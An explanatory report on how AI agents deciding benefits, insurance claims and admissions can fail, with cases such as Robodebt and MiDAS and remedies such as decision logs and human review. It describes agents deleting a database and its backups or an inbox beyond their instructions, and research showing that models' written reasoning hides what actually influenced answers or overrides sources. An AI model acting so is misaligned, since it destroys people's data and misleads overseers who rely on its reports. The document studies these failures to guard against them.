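Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, if they did not supply payslips, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and truthfully reported earning nothing. Averaging would make it look as though the student had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so the scheme would have demanded repayment.

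In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and pay another A$112 million. No error rate is meaningful here, because average income cannot establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even if that person did owe money.

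The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that officials had internal legal advice in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. Tribunal members later ruled against the method in individual cases, but the department did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court until 2019. Most people who received a demand had to disprove it themselves, often with payslips from years earlier.

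Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. A federal appeals court summarised the account of people who sued over it in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019). They said MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, sent a questionnaire when the result did not match their claim, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the sum in dispute.

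Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 with some human involvement. Staff helped, but they still approved thousands of false accusations. The state refunded about $21 million. The system lasted nearly two years partly because many people first heard of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

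The third system is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss required appointments or other tasks. Until April 2022, the law was that officials "must" reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently missed these without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software never changed. Officials still judged whether a person had a reasonable excuse, but as soon as they recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment.

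This continued until July 2024 and led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. Each person lost four weeks of income and had to apply again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody had made the decision that the law required. As with Robodebt, some people might have lost the payment even if the law had been followed. By December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,964 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445. The Ombudsman considered the compensation process unfair because people had to find old records to claim more for the agency's mistake.

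The department's policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. Quality checks missed the error, and a check against the agencies' own procedures could hardly have found it, because those procedures had not changed either. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department carried on for about four months after draft legal advice raised the risk in March 2024.

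The 964 people are a small part of the programme. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause, although the Ombudsman's finding covers only one legal provision. The penalties resumed in late October 2026 despite welfare groups' warnings about inadequate safeguards, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

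A benefits agent could repeat any of these mistakes, because one outdated sentence in its instructions would apply to every claimant. It might be better than Robodebt's software at noticing that a student had worked for only half the year, but it might notice this in some cases and miss it in others. The people affected would then be harder to find than Robodebt's victims, whom investigators could identify by searching for averaged debts.

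### After a storm and on offer day

Suppose a storm brings an insurer 5,000 claims in two days. Its policies have a £250 excess for storm damage and £1,000 for floods. A manager adds an instruction for the claims agent to treat standing water as a flood. Rain that comes through a broken roof also leaves standing water, so the agent deducts £750 too much from 2,000 policyholders, or £1.5 million in all. Every payment is under the limit and every letter is consistent with the rule, so the insurer would first learn of the error when someone who had read their policy complained.

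The other faults would be more visible. If every insurer's agent queries the same repair-price service on the same morning, the service slows down, and agents that retry without limit could crash it. If an agent deletes photographs of the storm damage while clearing duplicates, people will have repaired some of the damage by the time the insurer asks for new ones.

At a university, system failures do the most harm on the day it sends its offers. In the German school-leaving exam, 1.0 is the best grade and 4.0 the lowest pass. An admissions agent that treats higher numbers as better would rank all 300 German applicants in reverse order. Admissions officers make the decisions, but an officer who sees only a score would probably reject the strongest applicants and admit the weakest. The university can make late offers if it has places left. Withdrawing an offer is much harder, because the applicant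 may have turned down another university.

Traffic also peaks on offer day. If 8,000 applicants log in at nine o'clock while the agent is updating the same records, the logins and the updates may both fail. If the agent empties the decisions table, the previous night's backup will restore most decisions but not the corrections officers made that morning. The simplest precaution is to finish the agent's work the day before and remove its access to the records until the letters are out.

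### What current deployments leave to people

Allianz already uses agents to handle some claims after storms. Its Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, covers claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled during a power cut. Seven agents split the work, including checks on cover, weather and fraud, and a member of staff makes the final decision on the payout. Allianz says this cut processing time by 80%. The low limit and narrow type of claim keep individual mistakes small, but if a wrong rule caused an error of A$200 in each of 5,000 claims, the total would be A$1 million. To catch the problem, the staff member would have to notice a pattern across claims that each look reasonable.

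Government trials have given agents less to do. In January 2026 the UK government and Anthropic announced a pilot of an assistant on GOV.UK, the government's website, to guide jobseekers towards training and support. The announcement described no role for it in deciding benefit claims. An assistant like this can still apply a wrong rule to thousands of people by telling them they do not qualify for support. If they then never apply, the welfare office will have no refusals to review.

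### Testing the remedies

How much a remedy helps depends largely on how quickly the fault does its damage. Nobody could have pressed a stop button in the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took. A forced delay, a narrower token or a confirmation from a person would have worked, because each acts before the data is gone. An agent limited to predefined tools can still use one on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that an agent cannot "go rogue" because Railway's connection for agents offers only such tools.

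Backups help only if the agent's credentials do not give it access to them. PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. A single deletion can also remove copies kept in different locations. Google Cloud once deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, despite keeping copies in more than one region, though no AI agent was involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* notes that UniSuper had backups elsewhere, but members could not see their balances for a few weeks. A good backup therefore preserves the data but may not keep the service running. It also would not help the 2,000 policyholders with the wrong excess. For that, the insurer would need a record of which version of its instructions the agent used on each claim.

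Staged release, starting with a few cases and adding more if the results are good, would catch the excess error. A handler who checked the first 50 claims would find it in about 20 of them. A rarer fault that affects 2% of claims has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 claims, and the insurer would have to check about 150 to raise that chance to 95%. The handler also has to compare each claim with the policy itself, because a comparison with the agent's instructions would show no error.

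Some faults appear only when an agent works at full scale. Summer Yue, the AI safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox, had first tested it on a dummy inbox. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) recounts that the agent lost her instruction to confirm before acting because the real inbox was so large. An insurer should therefore include its longest and messiest claims in the early stages, and test the agent on simulated storm claims before it handles real ones.

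Rate limits reduce the number of people affected before someone notices a fault. Suppose the claims agent settles 400 storm claims an hour and a handler spots the wrong excess after six hours. By then the agent has settled 2,400 claims, about 960 of them wrongly. At 50 an hour, it would have settled 300, about 120 of them wrongly. But clearing all 5,000 claims would take 100 hours instead of 12 or 13, while people wait for money to repair their roofs. It seems best to start slowly after any change to the instructions and speed up once handlers have checked a sample. Rate limits also protect shared services, provided they count retries.

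A stop control is more useful for faults that last hours or years, and it has to work from outside the agent. Yue had to switch off her computer, which would have done nothing if the agent had been running on a supplier's servers. The insurer should be able to cancel the agent's access to its tools and hold queued payments. The stop also has to cover every route to the same harm. After the Australian department paused cancellations in July 2024, another 45 people lost their payments through automatic cancellations under a different section of the law, which the department did not pause until September.

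Stopping the agent leaves the work undone, so the organisation needs a manual fallback. At 20 minutes a claim, ten handlers can settle about 240 claims in an eight-hour day, so 5,000 claims would take them 21 working days. The insurer would have to decide in advance which claims come first, perhaps by sending a fixed emergency payment to every household without a usable home and leaving damaged fences for later. It would also need policy records and a way to pay that do not depend on the agent or its supplier. Handlers lose the skill of settling small claims if the agent does all of them for years, so some should go to handlers every month even when the agent is working well.

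## Transparency failures: missing notice, reasons and records

To challenge a decision, a person needs to know that an agent was involved, why the decision went against them and what evidence the agent used. The three transparency failures are therefore missing notice, absent or untrue reasons, and missing records.

### A refused claim for housing support

Suppose a tenant applies to renew her housing support. The benefits office's AI agent checks the address register and finds a second adult listed at her flat, a lodger who moved out in March but never changed his registration. The agent's long-term memory also holds a note from a review two years ago that she "may have a partner". The agent flags the case as a possible undeclared partner, and a caseworker refuses the renewal. The letter gives the reason as "insufficient evidence of circumstances".

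The tenant assumes that someone read her file and wanted more proof of income, so she sends payslips, although proof that the lodger had left would have settled the matter.

| What is missing | Claimant | Caseworker | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an agent acted | Does not know to ask for a review of an automated check | May mistake the agent's summary for a colleague's notes | Does not know to order the office to produce the agent's records |
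| True reasons | Sends the wrong documents | Sees "possible partner" but not the register entry or the old note | Cannot judge whether the real reason was lawful |
| A usable record | Cannot show that the agent relied on an outdated entry | Cannot answer her questions or find other people with the same problem | Has to rely on what the office thinks happened |

An office can get one of these right and the others wrong. If the letter had mentioned the lodger, the tenant could have corrected the mistake without learning about the agent. If it had mentioned only the agent, she would probably still have sent payslips. The true reason matters most to her, but the record matters more to the court. The office can add a notice or correct a reason after she complains, but it has to make the record at the time because the register may have changed by then.

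### Why an agent's own explanation may be wrong

If the office asked the agent why it flagged the case, the agent would give a fluent answer, but its confidence would not be evidence that the answer was correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its earlier answer. It can reread the file and pick a reason that fits, as a new caseworker could, and that reason may be correct.

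Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an account written afterwards, because the reasoning could have influenced the answer. It can still leave out something that mattered. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises the early results. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose an answer because of the order of the options, but never mentioned the order. In 2025,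 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. If a benefits agent omitted the influence of claimants' nationality as often, an auditor who only read its reasoning would miss most of the cases where nationality had made a difference.

Those models are now old, and claimants do not write the desired answer on their forms. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants, looking for influences that nobody had planted. It identified characteristics that shifted a model's decisions by more than chance would explain, then discarded those that the model's reasoning mentioned. Some influences on hiring decisions remained, so a university could not rule out bias in its admissions agent by reading the agent's reasoning.

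Reasoning can also look responsible while addressing the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents. On one set of sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning justified overriding the source, sometimes by calling it misinformation. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so. By contrast, 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was classed as faithful. Someone reading Claude's reasoning without the original instruction would have seen a careful safety assessment and no sign of a problem. Similarly, a benefits agent could write a sensible paragraph about forged tenancy agreements when it had been told only to compare two rent figures.

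*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found evidence that explanations are useful. It gave one model another model's explanation of a decision and asked it to predict the other model's decision in a slightly different case. The explanations helped for every model tested, correcting 11.0% to 36.5% of the predictor's mistakes. A predictor that got 30 cases in 100 wrong without explanations would get about 19 to 27 wrong with them. Individual explanations could still be badly misleading. In one example, a model explained its choice about whether a vehicle should swerve, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it made a choice that contradicted its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

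Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model can copy a hint without any reasoning, which may partly explain the poor results in hint tests. An agent's reasoning is therefore probably more reliable when it adds up twelve rent payments than when it judges whether a claimant seems honest. Bias is more likely in the judgement of honesty, and the claimant has more need to know the true reason for it.

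### Changing one fact and running the case again

A more direct way to find out what influenced a decision is to change one fact, as in a matched-application test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ordinary requests to models. In one example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 runs. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested a range. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one run in 30.

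The welfare office could do the same with the tenant's case. Suppose the agent flags it in 27 of 30 runs with the original file, 4 of 30 without the lodger's entry and 11 of 30 without the old note about a partner. The lodger's entry has the larger effect, but the note also makes a flag much more likely.

Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 in model fees on a full investigation of one behaviour. An agent's case involves many more steps and would cost more, though probably still far less than an appeal. The office would need a copy of the records as they stood on the day and access to the same version of the model. It would also have to disconnect the agent from live systems, or the agent might send the tenant another request for documents on each rerun. The test covers only the facts that someone thinks to change.

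Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate another model's internal activity into descriptions, and asked it to predict which changes to a request would alter that model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually included both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a causal link between them.

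### Explaining a chain of steps

Even a perfect explanation of the model's last answer would not explain the refusal. The agent's final output may be "two adults registered, possible partner", which the register entry explains. But if the agent checked the register only because of the old note in its memory, a neighbour with an equally outdated entry and no such note would have kept her support. The tenant's lawyer would want to know about the note, which an explanation of the final step would leave out.

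*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the standard methods for explaining a model's predictions do not extend to agents. SHAP, a popular method, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction by comparing results across every combination of inputs. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for a scoring tool that uses ten facts. This works when the tool can still produce a score with some facts missing. But an agent's steps depend on each other. If an agent never looks up the address, it has nothing to compare, so most combinations of steps produce no result.

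An agent's error can take several steps to cause a visible failure. Zhu and colleagues describe an error that limits the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that and causes a visible failure only at the seventh step. An explanation of any one step would make the agent's choice look reasonable, given the information it had. Existing methods also do not show which memories an agent retrieved or ignored. An investigator therefore needs a record of the whole sequence, but according to Zhu and colleagues, few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning, intermediate results or messages between agents.

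### What a decision log should contain

Software engineers usually keep logs to find crashes and slow responses. A decision log has to let someone who was not involved follow the case from beginning to end. For an AI agent, it should contain:

- the event that started the case, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools that the agent used
- every record the agent read, including its long-term memory, with the date and the facts it took from each
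- every tool call, with its inputs and result, including failed attempts
- every limit that the software checked, and anything a person approved or changed
- the decision and the exact reason that the organisation sent to the person
- the model's own explanation, labelled as such so that nobody mistakes it for an established cause
- any later correction, complaint or appeal

Here is a shortened log for the claims agent. A leaking boiler has ruined a policyholder's carpet, and the invoice for a new carpet is £960.

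| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Claim form received. Model version 3.1, instructions version 12 |
| 10:02:15 | Read policy: escaping water covered, excess £250 |
| 10:02:31 | Read invoice: £960. File fingerprint 8f2c |
| 10:02:40 | Looked up carpet price: £700. Price list dated January 2024 |
| 10:02:52 | Invoice 37% above list price, limit 25%. Referred to a claims handler |
| 14:20:05 | Handler 17 viewed invoice and list price, approved £700 |
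| 14:20:09 | Payment of £450 sent, accepted |
| 14:20:30 | Letter sent. Reason: "The invoice was above the usual price for this carpet" |

The file fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the invoice. If anyone alters the file later, its code will no longer match the one recorded, so the insurer can detect the change without copying the invoice into the log.

Suppose the policyholder complains in November 2026. The insurer finds from the log that the price list was almost three years old, and that the handler saw the price but not its date. It can correct this payment and search for every other claim that used the same list. If the log had recorded only "£450 paid, approved by handler 17", the insurer would probably have blamed the handler. The agent must not be able to edit its own log, because a mistaken clean-up could delete the evidence.

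### What developers disclose about their agents

An organisation that buys an agent depends partly on what the developer is willing to reveal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using public documents and corrections from the developers. Eight of the 45 concerned safety and evaluation. The index found no public information for 135 (56%) of these 240 entries, eight for each agent.

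The gaps were largest for business platforms, the products that an insurer or welfare office would be most likely to buy. These platforms lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat-based agents. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Claude Code was the only one with information in all eight categories.

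For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Business platforms generally leave this to the customer, so the charity would have to tell a clinic that the donations agent had written the emails. Six agents identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser would, so a website owner could not easily tell them from human visitors. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only a summary of their reasoning, without details of their tool use.

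These figures measure public documentation rather than behaviour, so an agent with no published safety tests may have passed some, and business customers may receive reports that the public never sees. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers made substantive comments. Some products will also have changed since the end of 2025. Still, the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents can do but limited information about safety.

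### Rights to notice and an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Organisations must disclose that they make such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

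The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the main ruling on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

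The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The welfare office therefore could not comply by sending the tenant its agent's full log. It also could not safely rely on the agent's own account, because a plausible reason that did not produce the decision would not qualify. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The office could find this out by rerunning the tenant's case without the lodger's entry.

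The ruling covers decisions that software makes alone, and the welfare office would point out that a caseworker refused the renewal. That defence might be weak, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score is an automated decision if the organisation receiving it draws strongly on it. The agent's flags might also count as automated decisions if caseworkers nearly always follow them, although a flag for more checks is further from a final decision than a credit score is.

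The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and deciding university admissions, but not handling household insurance claims or charitable gifts. High-risk systems must record events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people that the system is helping to decide their case. Anyone significantly affected by the decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if an official made the final decision. These duties would benefit the tenant, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and admissions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with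 an AI system, unless this is obvious, does not depend on whether the system is high-risk.

Australia's new rule takes effect on 10 December 2026 and requires less. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, gives three conditions for the rule to apply. A computer program must make a decision or do something substantially and directly related to making it. It must be a decision that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The program must also use that person's personal information. If all three conditions are met, the organisation must state in its privacy policy what kinds of information the program uses and what kinds of decisions it makes or helps to make.

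The rule can still apply when a person approves the decision. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that it can cover recommendations and rankings that substantially influence someone's decision, and even spreadsheets with automated formulas, so it would probably cover the benefits agent's flags. But the tenant would learn from the privacy policy only that the office uses address records in automated checks. As OAIC acknowledges, the rule gives her no right to be notified, request information or contest the decision. Western Australian law has gone further since 1 July 2026, requiring the public bodies and other organisations it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for human intervention.

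The federal rule could still improve on current practice. In October 2025 OAIC looked at the websites of 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they automated decisions, and two others seemed to do so without disclosing it in the information they have to publish. OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 used automation. The penalties for failing to meet the Privacy Act's transparency requirements are modest for a large insurer, at up to $66,000 according to MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement*.

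### Fraud prevention, trade secrets and the privacy of logs

Governments often argue that explaining how they detect fraud would help people commit it. A Dutch court considered this argument in February 2020, in a case about SyRI, a system that combined data from tax, benefits and other public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. SyRI was not a language model or an agent. The government refused to publish SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The law also did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had analysed their data.

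The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. This meant the judges could not assess the government's assurances about it.

The fraud argument is stronger against publishing a system's rules than against giving a person the reason for their own refusal. Suppose the welfare office refuses 500 renewals, and 25 of these claimants are hiding a partner. If every letter names the register entry behind the refusal, the other 475 can check it for mistakes. The 25 learn how the office caught them, and some may register their partner at another address next time. The office can reduce this risk by keeping exact thresholds secret and checking some cases at random, since claimants cannot avoid a random check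 by learning the rules. The GDPR also allows governments to restrict people's rights by law to protect social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

Trade secrets seem to be a weaker reason for withholding an explanation, because a claimant rarely needs anything that a competitor would want. Telling the tenant that she would have kept her support without the lodger's entry reveals almost nothing about the software. Someone might work out a scoring rule from thousands of such answers, but one answer per refusal would reveal little of it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A more common obstacle may be that the office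 doesn't have the information. As Staufer and colleagues note, a business that builds an agent on someone else's platform cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. It can at least insist on a contract that provides for complete logs and access to older model versions.

The privacy risk from logs is harder to avoid. A complete log of the tenant's case would include her income, her rent, an official's old guess about her romantic relationships and the movements of a lodger who had not applied for anything. Deleting the log early would limit what a breach could expose, but it could also destroy evidence of a mistake that may be needed years later. Robodebt, for example, continued for more than four years before the government stopped it.

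The office could keep two records. A short decision record, containing only the facts the agent used and the reason based on them, could be kept for years. Full documents and the model's written reasoning could go into a restricted store, which the office would empty once the time for an appeal had passed. The office could not rerun the case after that, but if a fault in the address register came to light three years later, it could still find the tenant from one line in the decision record, such as "address register, second adult at flat, read 4 May".

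## Human review as a safeguard for all five risks

A person who checks an agent's work can prevent some mistakes that a decision log would only help an organisation find afterwards. Rules in very different fields rely on human review. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions. According to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Singapore's framework recommends human approval before an agent deletes something, makes a payment or takes a final decision in a high-risk field, as summarised in LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

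Human review is attractive partly because it can catch problems that nobody predicted. For example, a claims handler can notice a forged letterhead without a rule to check letterheads. A reviewer can also be held accountable for the decision.

But a reviewer can do this only under certain conditions. Suppose the benefits agent flags a school catering worker whose income halved in April. The caseworker needs time to open the file and access to the payslips, because the agent's summary will repeat any mistake the agent made. She also needs to know enough about school catering jobs to recognise that an unpaid Easter holiday could explain the drop. And she must be able to reject the flag without her manager counting it against her.

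### Fifty seconds per case

Suppose an AI agent at a large welfare office makes 5,000 benefits recommendations a day, and ten caseworkers check them all. If each caseworker spends seven hours a day only on checking, they have about 50 seconds per case. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 250 errors among the cases they check each day.

| Share of errors caught | Caught per day | Missed per day | Missed in 250 working days |
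|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 25 | 6,250 |
| 50% | 125 | 125 | 31,250 |
| 10% | 25 | 225 | 56,250 |

Caseworkers can also overturn recommendations that were right. If they catch a share *d* of the wrong ones and overturn a share *a* of the right ones, then:

errors left each day = 250 × (1 − *d*) + 4,750 × *a*

Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so review reduces total errors only if the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers catch (*d*) is more than 19 times the share of correct ones they overturn (*a*). If hurried caseworkers overturn just 2% of correct recommendations, they create 95 new errors a day and have to catch more than 38% of the agent's errors to reduce the total.

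### Automation bias

Even with enough time, people may defer to the system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI system's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

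The effect looks smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a mistaken one after good advice 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% counts all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures. Still, committing to an answer first may have helped. A caseworker could do the same by writing down her own view before reading the agent's recommendation, though 50 seconds would probably be too little time.

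Results also depend on who takes part. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. This is somewhat encouraging for a welfare office with trained staff, although the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

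The design of the review form may matter as much as the reviewer's training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a claims handler can approve a payment with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the insurer is encouraging approvals.

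Simply warning staff not to trust the agent could backfire. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. With 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, a little extra suspicion can cause more mistakes than it prevents.

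### Approval fatigue

Approving an agent's actions one at a time is especially tiring, and reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so users are not necessarily being careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may review more carefully when they have one substantial thing to judge, although they may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

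Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked the command in 937 cases (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

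Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but real users may not be much more careful, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A doubtful benefits case is harder to recognise than a dangerous command, so the testers' detection rate of 13.6% is only a rough guide. At that rate, the ten caseworkers would catch 34 of the day's 250 errors and miss 216.

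### PxDx and nH Predict

Two US lawsuits concern whether people made the decisions that health insurers attributed to them. The systems involved, Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, are not language-model agents.

Rucker and colleagues report that Cigna's PxDx system allowed the company's doctors to reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even at 50 seconds each, they would have needed more than 4,000 hours.

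Cigna disputes this account. It called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Policyholders had sued in California in July 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let some of them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits. Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* explains that the plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. Like the early rulings in the State Farm case, this ruling did not determine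 what the insurer did.

The case was still in the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs left. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent other policyholders. The court's existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

The dispute over nH Predict is about reviewers' freedom to disagree with the tool. nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off nursing care. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, the privately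 run version of the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Optum, the UnitedHealth business behind the tool, denies this. It told Becker's that qualified physicians make the decisions and that the tool only helps to plan patients' recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

Many reports give nH Predict an error rate of 90%. Potter traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials is likely below 90%.

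Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. Applied to a single projected stay of 20 days, that would allow a difference of less than five hours. A reviewer under such a target might have enough time and information to judge the projection but still feel unable to disagree with it.

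The court has not decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it designed and oversaw the tool and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The order also cites a Senate staff report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the tool. That increase is a reason to investigate but does not show who made the decisions.

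Under a timetable from May 2026, the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, according to *Scheduling Order* (2026).

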